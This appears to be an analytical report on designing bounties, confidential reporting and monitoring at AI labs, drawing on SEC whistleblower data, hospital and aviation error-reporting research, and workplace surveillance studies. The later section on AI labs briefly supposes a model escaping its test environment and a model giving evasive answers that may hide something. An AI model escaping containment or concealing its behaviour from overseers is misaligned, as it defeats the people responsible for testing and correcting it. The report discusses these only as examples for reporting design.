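The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The programme began in 2011 and had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Employees and other insiders made up about 62% of recipients in fiscal year 2024. The 2025 figures below come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*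 (2026).

| Fiscal year, ending in September | Awards to individuals | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | More than $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | More than $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | More than $158 million |

These totals are a poor measure of how much useful information the SEC received, because a few large cases can dominate a year. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million. Awards also depend on the SEC's willingness to punish companies. Its enforcement actions fell to 348 in 2026 and the money it secured fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). An AI bounty based on a share of fines would be worth very little if no regulator imposed any.

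The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and 27,000 in 2025. Two people sent more than 14,000 of them in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025, so tips from everyone else rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. The number of awards was far smaller. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five in 2025. Tips on this scale could easily overwhelm a new AI regulator with a small staff.

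The SEC also partly addresses Hanson's worry about informers who wait, because it can pay less to whistleblowers who delay unreasonably. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for this reason and another four because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

Employees don't have to tell their company before going to the SEC, but they may receive a larger award if they do. In 2024 one whistleblower received more than $37 million after repeatedly raising a problem internally, which led the employer to investigate and turn itself in. Around 2020, the SEC reported that roughly four in five of the employees it paid had first raised the problem internally or knew that their managers were already aware of it. Its report for 2025 gives no comparable figure. This shows that a bounty and internal reporting can coexist, but these employees won awards and had a financial reason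 to try internal channels first, so they are hardly typical of employees in general.

### Why people come forward

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

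At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have some moral motive. Money played a part in 27% of cases and a grudge in at least 33%. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the facts were unclear in some cases). Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it.

Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to look for signs that people had exaggerated their own nobility. They also cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they had filed lawsuits that could make them rich. But motives are difficult to judge from interviews and newspaper articles, and most people have more than one.

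Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them, so the low figure for money doesn't mean that rewards are unimportant. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers, perhaps with more than the SEC's 10% to 30%. They rely mainly on other research, because their own sample includes only people who did report, mostly famous ones who succeeded. That sample can't show how many others kept quiet for lack of a reward. Even if it were representative, 30 cases are so few that the true share of whistleblowers motivated by money could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

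In these cases, fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of whistleblowers, social pressure at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on their report at least 40%. A bounty can compensate for retaliation, but it doesn't make managers more likely to listen, and it may make the social pressure worse.

### When money discourages people

If most whistleblowers act from conscience, paying them could lead to fewer reports, an effect economists call crowding out. An employee who would have reported a danger out of duty may start to see reporting as a way to earn money, and lose interest if the money seems too small or uncertain.

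Some experiments have found that rewards can reduce reporting. Feldman and Lobel (2010) gave employees hypothetical cases of misconduct and found that rewards could be counterproductive where people already felt a strong moral duty to report. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) found that a reward programme could discourage people from reporting a fraud that seemed too small to qualify. The SEC's $1 million threshold creates this situation, and a bounty for AI violations would also need a threshold. Many of the problems a lab most needs to hear about, such as near misses and badly run evaluations, would fall below it.

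Other experiments have not found crowding out. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which concluded that rewards generally make people more likely to report wrongdoing but that the evidence on moral motives is conflicting. These findings may be compatible, since a large and likely payment can outweigh any loss of moral motivation, while a small or doubtful one may not. A bounty could therefore bring out more reports of serious violations and fewer reports of minor problems at the same lab. Much of this research uses hypothetical situations or small stakes, so it is unclear how strong either effect would be among people whose careers and friendships are at risk.

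Colleagues' reactions matter too. In the cartel game, players almost never cooperated again after a secret report, although they were strangers who had lost about a euro. People who work together for years have more to lose. Beri and Baker expect AI whistleblowers to face serious social consequences because so many researchers in the industry know one another. A reward may make these worse by leading colleagues to doubt the informer's motives. It is harder to believe that someone exposed a rigged safety test out of conscience if they have just received $10 million for it.

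Anonymity would protect informers from some of this. But in a small team, people who don't know who informed may suspect everyone and stop asking the casual questions that reveal mistakes.

### Reports that stay inside the company

Most of these studies count reports that reached a court or regulator. Stubben and Welch (2020) looked instead at reports employees made through their companies' own systems. Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. If more reports mainly reflected more misconduct, these companies should have had more legal trouble. A low number of reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company has few problems.

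This doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer laws. Employees may also report problems only where managers already tend to fix them. In either case, a company that pressed its staff to file more reports might gain nothing. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something outside the companies' control that changed how easily people could report, much as the appeals courts changed the rewards for suing.

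Business groups want to protect internal reporting systems by reducing rewards for people who bypass them. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) suggests capping rewards at 10% for whistleblowers who don't use internal channels first. This could help a well-run company fix problems sooner. But Heese and colleagues found that people tended to skip internal channels in badly governed companies that were more likely to retaliate, so the cap would often penalise those with the best reasons for going outside. The SEC instead pays more to people who report internally, which is safer because it doesn't punish those who can't.

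The evidence for rewards comes almost entirely from deliberate wrongdoing. The False Claims Act targets people who knowingly cheat the government, and students in the cartel game had to agree to collude. A bounty for proven, deliberate violations, such as falsifying a safety evaluation, would be similar enough to these schemes that a lab or regulator could expect more reports. A bounty for Quinn's vaguer offence, which people could commit by accident, would be too different to support that expectation. These schemes also offer little to someone who has made a mistake. If an AI bounty followed the SEC in paying less to people involved in the problem, it would offer the least money to the person who made the error, who is also the most likely to know about it.

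## Does fear of blame keep people from reporting errors? Evidence from medicine and aviation

Hospitals and airlines have spent decades trying to get staff to report their own mistakes. Rather than pay for reports, both have usually tried, with mixed success, to promise that an honest report won't end a career. It is hard to measure whether such promises bring more errors to light, because errors that everyone keeps quiet about rarely appear in any record.

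### Eight hospital units

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, describes a patient who had just had heart surgery. A bag of lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, was hanging in place of heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the error, more than 24 hours after admission. Edmondson wanted to know whether some teams are better than others at catching such errors before they do harm.

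She studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and staff could also send them confidential written reports. The investigators counted drug errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The rate varied tenfold between units, from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

Edmondson separately surveyed the nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of 289 replied. She expected to find fewer errors in units with good leaders and good working relationships, but found more.

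| How staff rated their unit | Rank correlation with detected errors |
|---|---|
| The nurse manager coaches staff well | 0.74 |
| The nurse manager sets a clear direction | 0.74 |
| The unit performs well | 0.76 |
| Relationships in the unit are good | 0.74 |
| Staff are willing to report errors | 0.55 (not statistically significant) |
| Mistakes are not held against people | 0.44 (not statistically significant) |

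A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the units came in the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

The better-led units either made more mistakes or hid fewer. Suppose frightened staff in one unit make 20 errors and hide 16, while staff in another make 12 and hide three. Investigators will record four errors in the first unit and nine in the second. Edmondson concluded that something like this had happened, and that where errors have serious consequences, the recorded count may depend more on staff's willingness to report errors than on how many they make.

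She had several reasons for preferring this explanation. The relationship became slightly stronger when she adjusted for the severity of patients' illnesses, so it probably wasn't due to better units treating sicker patients. Unpreventable bad reactions to drugs were no more common in the better-led units, so those units were probably not just using more drugs or keeping fuller charts. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but for errors that also showed up in the charts it was 0.31 and could have been due to chance.

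A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, then observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit considered it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* adds that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

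The study is famous, but it covers only eight units. With so few, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be due to chance. The survey questions that dealt most directly with reporting and blame were the most weakly related to the error count. Edmondson acknowledges that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her evidence that open units reveal more of their errors is good for such a small study, but she had no direct evidence that they make fewer.

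### Teams that talk about their mistakes

Edmondson tested the idea on a larger scale in 1999, with 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. In all, 427 team members rated their team's psychological safety and how often the team did things that help people learn, such as asking for feedback, seeking help, discussing errors and trying new methods. Managers outside the team who received its work also rated this behaviour.

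Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with the members' own ratings of learning and at 0.60 with the managers' ratings. The correlation with managers' ratings is more convincing, because members who are happy with their team may rate it highly on everything, which would inflate only the first correlation. Members' confidence in the team's abilities explained much less, so the link between safety and learning was not simply a result of confidence. Psychologically safer teams also performed better, but that link disappeared once Edmondson controlled for learning. This fits her theory that safety improves a team's work by letting its members learn.

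Two product development teams illustrate this. One talked to more than a hundred customers and changed its project's goal as a result. A member of the other said some colleagues wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it because they worried about "getting their hands slapped". That team hired an outside firm to interview customers, and one member later described following a lot of blind alleys. An AI safety team afraid to question a test its managers designed could waste months in the same way.

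Nobody counted errors at the furniture company, and discussing them was only one part of what Edmondson called learning. She also surveyed the teams only once, so some may have felt safe because they were already successful. The managers' ratings of learning and performance were so closely correlated (0.81) that they may partly reflect a general impression of each team.

### Do safer teams report more errors or fewer?

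Health workers often give fear as a reason for not reporting errors. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review, describes a survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They worried about blame, demotion and financial penalties, and expected no support from their managers. In a survey of 924 nurses on 50 units of a large American hospital, *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses* found more error reporting where nurses felt psychologically safe.

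*Prevalence and its associated factors of medical error reporting among healthcare professionals* (Eshetie, Aytenew and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 Ethiopian studies covering 6,745 people. About 43% of health workers reported errors. Fear of administrative sanctions was associated with 0.4 times the odds of reporting. If someone without that fear had a 50% chance of reporting, someone with it would have a 29% chance. The margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.76, so the true effect could be much larger or quite small. Reporting rates also ranged from 12.5% to 90.2% across the studies, and most of the studies concerned bad reactions to drugs, which may be nobody's fault.

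These studies mostly record what people say about their own reporting. When researchers count actual reports, the evidence is less clear. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for studies that compared psychological safety with a measure more objective than opinion, and found only nine. Five had significant results, but not all in the same direction. Leroy and colleagues (2012) found that psychologically safer nursing teams in Belgium reported fewer errors that harmed patients. Brimhall and colleagues (2023) also found fewer reported errors in psychologically safer groups at an American hospital. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that many reports can indicate either high or low psychological safety.

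Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, analysed 1,500 staff questionnaires and three years of incident reports from an 832-bed Japanese university hospital. Departments with higher psychological safety had markedly fewer incidents per member of staff (standardised estimate −0.67). Edmondson's 1996 study counted something different, which may be why the two results look like opposites.

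| Where | What researchers counted | In teams with a safer climate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight American hospital units (1996) | Errors that did harm or could have, found by investigators and through staff reports | More |
| Belgian nursing teams (2012) | Reported errors that harmed a patient | Fewer |
| 47 work groups at an American hospital (2023) | Reported medical errors | Fewer |
| Japanese university hospital (2026) | Reported incidents that affected a patient, excluding near misses | Fewer |

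Mistakes that visibly harm a patient are difficult to hide, so a count of harmful incidents depends more on how many mistakes people make and less on how many they admit. Near misses are much easier to hide, so a team that speaks openly could report more of them and, having learned from them, harm fewer patients. This would explain most of the table, although nobody has shown it within a single study. The American result from 2023 fits less well because that count was not limited to errors that did harm.

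The Japanese result has other possible explanations. Hata and colleagues surveyed staff in April 2021 about incidents from 2018 to 2020. Staff in a department that had just been through a run of accidents and investigations may have felt less safe because of them. The researchers also had to drop the statement "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" because the answers did not fit with the rest of the scale, so their score leaves out the item closest to fear of blame. They also chose a hospital that already encouraged incident reports, whereas in a more punitive hospital, a department that reports few incidents may be hiding them.

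A lab that uses reports to measure safety should therefore count near misses separately from incidents that did harm. Rewarding teams for low totals would encourage them to stop reporting near misses, which are the easiest to hide.

### How aviation got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. The plane descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through United's new internal scheme, and United warned its other pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says United had also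 told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that its crews found the wording of clearances confusing, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. The FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licences, and the pilots' union told it that a different body had to receive the reports. The union suggested NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The FAA agreed to pay for the programme and let NASA run it.

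NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In that time, staff sent 130 alerts about possible hazards and received replies about 108 of them. Much the same people could have reported to the FAA a year earlier, so the number of reports NASA received is strong evidence that it matters who receives them. The union's backing and better publicity probably helped too, so the comparison isn't perfect.

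Anyone involved in aviation can send a report. An experienced analyst reads it, removes anything that could identify the person who sent it, and keeps the details of what happened. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and keeps a searchable database of reports with names removed. According to FAA (2021) guidance, NASA has never breached confidentiality.

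Confidentiality is only part of the protection. The FAA can't use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against a pilot, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, perhaps because a controller saw the aircraft stray from its assigned height. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if certain conditions are met. Rotor & Wing International quotes them from the FAA's guidance:

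- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days.

NASA also denies confidentiality to people who confess to crimes, and passes their reports to the relevant authorities with their names attached. The system thus protects much the same conduct as a just culture does.

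These rules also give pilots a selfish reason to report. A pilot who thinks nobody noticed a mistake gains little from the waiver, but one who suspects that a controller saw it can avoid a penalty by reporting it. In the model used earlier for lab employees, the waiver is worth most when *d*, the chance that the error would come out anyway, is high. Airlines' monitoring of flight data may raise *d* further. Aviation's success is therefore partly evidence for combining immunity with a realistic chance of discovery, and it doesn't show how many pilots would report out of goodwill alone.

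The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports and a monthly intake now generally above 10,000. The February 2026 intake was lower, at 8,846. More than half of those reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics.

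Flying has not become 22 times as dangerous since 1976, so the growth in reports must have other causes, such as more flights, easier forms and airlines passing on reports from their own schemes. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. They are more useful for finding a problem than for measuring how common it is. Even so, most reports lead to no immediate warning. The system has issued about 8,150 alerts in 50 years, or one for every 280 reports.

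Proving that the system has saved lives is harder, because nobody can count the crashes it may have prevented. But it has certainly influenced how crews work. Its reports contributed to a 1981 rule that bans crews from distracting activities during critical parts of a flight. They also led airlines to rename the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to make clear that this pilot has a job to do.

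### Denmark changes the law

Danish air traffic controllers once had good reason not to report near misses, because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports under the country's freedom of information law. After the head of the controllers' association described these problems on national television, parliament passed a law in 2001 that required aviation staff to report incidents and protected them when they did.

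Unlike the American system, the Danish law makes reporting compulsory. Staff who report within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline unless there was an accident, sabotage, or negligence due to drink or drugs. Anyone who breaks confidentiality can be punished.

Denmark's air traffic control company received 15 reports in the year before the new system started and 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004). Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The actual number of these incidents is very unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably been hiding most of them. Most of the other new reports were about less serious events that almost nobody had reported before.

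The change in reporting in Denmark was unusually large and sudden. But the country introduced a legal duty to report, immunity and confidentiality together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. A duty alone would probably have achieved little, because air traffic controllers could ignore it whenever nobody else had seen the incident. The figures also don't show whether controllers made fewer mistakes afterwards.

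### Just culture in hospitals

American hospitals have widely adopted just culture, but with less evidence that it works. In *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, Edwards (2018) found that most of the hospitals he surveyed had introduced it and that many of their leaders thought it had helped. But the adopters did no better on objective measures of quality than the other hospitals. Edwards suspects that blame persists in peer review, in which doctors judge each other's cases.

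Surveys of hospital staff support his doubts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality runs a national survey of patient-safety culture, which asks whether staff feel their mistakes are held against them. On the older version, an average of about 44% of answers about punishment were favourable in 2014 and 47% in 2018, among the lowest scores for any topic. A newer version has produced scores a little above 60%, but it uses different questions, so the increase doesn't show that hospitals have become more forgiving. Teamwork scores about 80% on the same survey.

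A hospital can adopt a just-culture policy without changing how each unit responds to mistakes. Edmondson found large differences in openness between units of the same hospital, even though they all worked under the same policies. Senior managers may not know which units have staff who are afraid to report errors, because a unit that makes very few errors can send in just as few reports.

Training seems popular, but its effects are uncertain. A children's hospital in Salt Lake City added psychological safety to its training for new staff, partly because event reporting had fallen between 2020 and 2022. More than 90% of new staff, about 2,000 people, have since taken it. *“Just” Speaking Up Requires Increasing Psychological Safety* (Silva, Henricksen and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff on one pilot unit said they were less anxious and got on better with their colleagues. One had noticed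 that a patient was getting the wrong feed and felt comfortable enough to tell the nurse. But the paper gives no figures on whether event reporting recovered.

Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in north-west England, has tried the restorative version of just culture that Sidney Dekker promotes. From 2016, its managers responded to incidents by asking who had been hurt and what they needed, and relied less on suspending staff during investigations. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, found that suspensions and dismissals fell, while reports of adverse events rose and more staff sought support. They estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's total costs.

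These results are encouraging but weak. The study looked at one trust before and after the change, with no similar trust for comparison, and Dekker was one of the researchers. Mersey Care also took over other health services during this period, which makes it harder to compare the number of reports from year to year. The fall in suspensions is the most reliable result because managers decide whom to suspend. It shows that they changed their own behaviour, which many hospitals with a just-culture policy can't show, but it is still unknown whether patients became safer.

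### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, was supposed to give a patient, Charlene Murphey, a sedative called Versed before a scan. She couldn't find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, so she used an override and took out vecuronium, a drug that causes paralysis, instead. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Murphey died. Vaught admitted her mistake as soon as she learned of it.

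The hospital fired Vaught and settled with the family, but it did not report the error to state or federal regulators as required. Federal inspectors learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors then charged Vaught, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

People who favour just culture disagree with the verdict more than they disagree with each other about what Vaught did. She picked up the wrong drug by mistake, which is human error. Using the override was a shortcut, and her lawyers argued that nurses at the hospital had to use it routinely because of problems with the cabinets. Ignoring the warnings is harder to excuse. Prosecutors called her conduct reckless, but the jury found her criminally negligent. The case supports Dekker's point that it matters who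 draws the line, because a panel of nurses might well have decided differently.

The American Nurses Association and many individual nurses warned that the conviction would discourage people from admitting errors. That is plausible, since prosecutors used Vaught's own account against her. But predictions, and surveys in which nurses say they will be more cautious, don't measure the effect. To measure it, researchers would need to compare actual reports before and after March 2022 and allow for other changes at the time. Reporting at the Salt Lake City hospital, for example, had already been falling since 2020. Kentucky's legislature took the fear seriously enough to pass a law in 2024 that protects health workers from criminal charges over most unintentional errors.

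The case also shows a limit of relying on trust alone. Vaught told the hospital what had happened, but the hospital concealed the death from regulators, and it took an anonymous informer to expose that. Prosecutors then charged Vaught, who had admitted her error, but charged nobody at the hospital for the concealment. A reward scheme would repeat this mistake if it punished the person who made an error more severely than those who covered it up.

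### Silence without fear

Fear is only one reason people don't report. Edmondson and Anita Tucker studied nurses in nine hospitals chosen for the quality of their nursing. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour. Most were problems such as missing supplies, which were not the nurse's fault and could be mentioned without embarrassment. Even so, nurses responded to 93% of the problems with a quick fix, such as borrowing supplies from the next ward, and told someone who might be able to deal with the cause only 7% of the time. They were busy, and they took pride in coping without bothering other people.

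An engineer might delete leaked test questions from the next model's training data and carry on without reporting the leak. A promise not to punish that engineer will make little difference if the obstacle is a long form or a deadline. Eshetie and colleagues found that trained health workers had about three times the odds of reporting errors than untrained ones did, which suggests that some of the untrained workers didn't know how or what to report.

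Feeling safe doesn't necessarily lead people to use a formal reporting system. Montgomery and colleagues describe a study by Jung and colleagues (2021) of 78 people in a department that treats cancer with radiation. Doctors felt the most psychologically safe, but other staff who felt less safe were more likely to use the reporting system. Perhaps the doctors could get a problem fixed by talking to a colleague. The department would then have no record of the problem, so nobody could tell whether it had happened before.

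The same researchers presented staff with five imaginary incidents involving a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to disaster than the last. Psychological safety had more effect on whether people would report a near miss when it had come close to causing harm. In a survey of 229 Jordanian nurses, about half thought that an error had to be serious to be worth reporting. A hospital or lab that wants to hear about minor near misses must therefore explain why they matter and promise not to punish anyone for them.

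Some errors go unreported because nobody knows about them. Even expert radiologists miss 10% to 15% of tumours when they read mammograms, and they can't report a miss they don't know about. Kim Adcock, who ran radiology for the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, used years of patient records to find the tumours that each radiologist had missed. He gave each radiologist their own results and let them look again at the X-rays they had misread. Trust alone would not have revealed these errors, but the radiologists needed to trust Adcock enough to learn from them. An AI lab could similarly compare its past safety evaluations with how its models behaved after release.

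### From wards and cockpits to AI labs

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied nine industries, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, for lessons about AI. They call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. They also found that schemes rarely both learn from mistakes and hold people responsible for them, because the possibility of being fined discourages people from reporting. This supports keeping error reports away from any office that pays bounties or imposes fines. AI researchers have no union as powerful as the one that told the FAA it couldn't receive pilots' reports, so a legislature or the labs would probably have to insist on the separation.

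Pilots and nurses do similar things thousands of times a day, so patterns soon emerge from their reports. A lab trains only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last, so it may never receive a second report of the same training error and must judge how serious the problem is from a single report. The difference is smaller for everyday work, because engineers run tests constantly and the AI agents now working inside labs take actions far more often than planes take off. Some kinds of near miss could therefore become common enough to reveal patterns.

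Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. NASA can protect an airline pilot by removing names and flight details, because thousands of other pilots might have made the same mistake. A report that a new model escaped its test environment could identify the lab, and perhaps the team. The details may also be trade secrets, or help someone attack the model. Labs could keep reports inside the company, as many airlines do in their own schemes. But NASA warns that worries about legal liability can then distort investigations, and that companies may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. Other companies also can't learn from reports that stay internal. TWA pilots flew into a mountain that United's pilots had already been warned about, because the warning had stayed inside United.

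People in AI also disagree more about what they should report. Air traffic controllers have rules for how far apart two aircraft must be, so they can usually tell when a pair has come too close. Medicine is less clear, and only about half of the Jordanian nurses were confident they knew what counted as a medication error. According to Wei and Heim, AI had no agreed definition of an incident as of July 2025. They define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, and an "issue" as a flaw that has not yet led to an incident.

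By that definition, the leaked test questions would be an issue, not an incident, for as long as the model stayed inside the lab. If a reporting scheme covered only incidents, the engineer could not use it until after the release, when it would be too late to repeat the test first. A lab could avoid this by asking staff in plain words for specific things, such as any test result they no longer trust. Alignment concerns would still be difficult to define. Two researchers can watch a model give the same evasive answer and disagree about whether it was hiding something, and they have no objective standard, like the minimum distance between aircraft, to settle the disagreement.

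## Does watching staff replace candour or destroy it?

A lab could also monitor what staff do and rely less on what they choose to report. People forget details and keep quiet when speaking up would harm them, whereas a log records the same facts regardless of what anyone wants. Labs also have valuable secrets, and someone who steals them won't confess just because the lab promises fair treatment.

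Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022 and 2023. According to the US indictment, he pasted text from the files into a notes program on his work laptop to avoid detection, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China. Google discovered both by checking its network records and camera footage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Surveillance was probably the only way to catch him, although he had been copying files for about a year before Google noticed.

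Different kinds of monitoring affect candour very differently. A lab can watch people by reading their messages, tracking their keystrokes or recruiting colleagues to inform on them. It can instead record what its systems do, such as which data went into a model and which version of a test the model took. Or it can let independent outsiders into the building.

Suppose staff who are not watched volunteer a share *c* of the problems they know about. Watching reveals a share *v* of problems by itself, and staff who are watched volunteer a share *w* of the rest. The lab then learns more by watching only if

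*v* + (1 − *v*)*w* > *c*

Suppose staff report 50% of problems when they aren't watched (*c*), and monitoring detects 30% (*v*). Watching then helps only if staff still report more than about 29% of the problems that monitoring misses (*w*). If they report 20% of those, the lab learns of 44% of its problems, fewer than before it started watching. If watching doesn't affect candour, the lab learns of 65%. For alignment concerns, *v* is close to zero because logs don't record an engineer's unease about a model, so almost any loss of candour leaves the lab worse informed.

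### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had nearly 190,000 unofficial informers by 1989. They reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends, as lab staff might under Quinn's bounties.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the lasting effects of having more informers in an area. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented. But its district offices also differed in how heavily they recruited, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could have different numbers of spies even if they were otherwise alike. Lichter and colleagues compared counties along these borders, and used a statistical method called an instrumental variable to isolate the part of a county's spy density that came from its district's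 general practice rather than from local conditions.

Counties with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions, and the difference lasted long after German reunification in 1990. In a 2016 version of the paper, Lichter and colleagues also found less social activity, lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), found fewer patents per person. That result is the most relevant to a research lab, but it doesn't appear in the abstracts of the later versions.

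The border comparison makes this good evidence that informers can damage trust. But the Stasi could ruin a person's career or put them in prison, while an engineer who dislikes a lab can resign. Many East Germans also read their files after reunification and learned who had informed on them, so discovering a betrayal may account for some of the lost trust. A lab should still be wary of assuming that suspicion has only benefits. If a bounty had a similar effect, cancelling it would not quickly restore the trust it had destroyed.

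### Employees under surveillance

Employers now mostly monitor staff with software, and demand for it more than doubled in April 2020, when many people began working from home. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to steal equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose.

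Companies may monitor staff because the staff already misbehave, so Thiel and colleagues also ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of the employees that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct, perhaps because they leave it to the monitor to decide what is acceptable.

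Thiel told Cowboy State Daily (2022) that most employees in his research reacted negatively to monitoring, particularly when employers used it to punish them. But he and his co-authors don't want companies to abandon monitoring. According to a summary by Advisory Board (2022), they think it can prevent accidents and improve performance if managers treat people fairly and explain what data they collect.

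Monitoring can also undo other efforts to encourage good behaviour. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, ran an experiment with gig workers who had opportunities to cheat. Workers cheated less after reading about the company's social responsibility or its code of ethics, but this effect largely disappeared when they also learned that the company was monitoring them. A lab's promise to give staff a fair hearing might likewise have little effect if the lab also installed tracking software.

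Jansen et al. (2025), in *Watched but not seen*, call the evidence that monitoring improves productivity "mixed at best" and cite studies linking it to stress, lower trust and more counterproductive behaviour. However, the average effects are small. A 2022 meta-analysis of dozens of studies by Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of about 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, which means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in that behaviour between employees. It found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance.

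These studies measured cheating, stress and output, not whether people admitted their mistakes. Cheating on a small task also differs greatly from hiding a failed safety evaluation. The research suggests that a lab would gain little from tracking keystrokes, but it doesn't show that ordinary monitoring will stop staff from speaking up.

### The missile crews who had to be perfect

Heavy scrutiny did more obvious harm in the US nuclear missile force. Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took monthly tests on launch procedures, codes and the safety of their weapons. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed 100% because commanders used the scores to help decide promotions. Some began sharing answers, including by text message.

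The Air Force announced the cheating in January 2014, after discovering it by chance while investigating officers for illegal drugs. The inquiry eventually implicated more than 90 people, about half of the base's launch officers, who had either cheated or known about it and said nothing. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

Investigators found that commanders had demanded perfection and micromanaged their crews to get it. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, visited the bases and described a climate of "undue stress and fear". She said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass. When the Air Force retested launch officers across the missile force, about 95% passed, so most of them knew the material. The Air Force then changed the monthly tests to pass or fail, which gave officers less reason to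 seek perfect scores.

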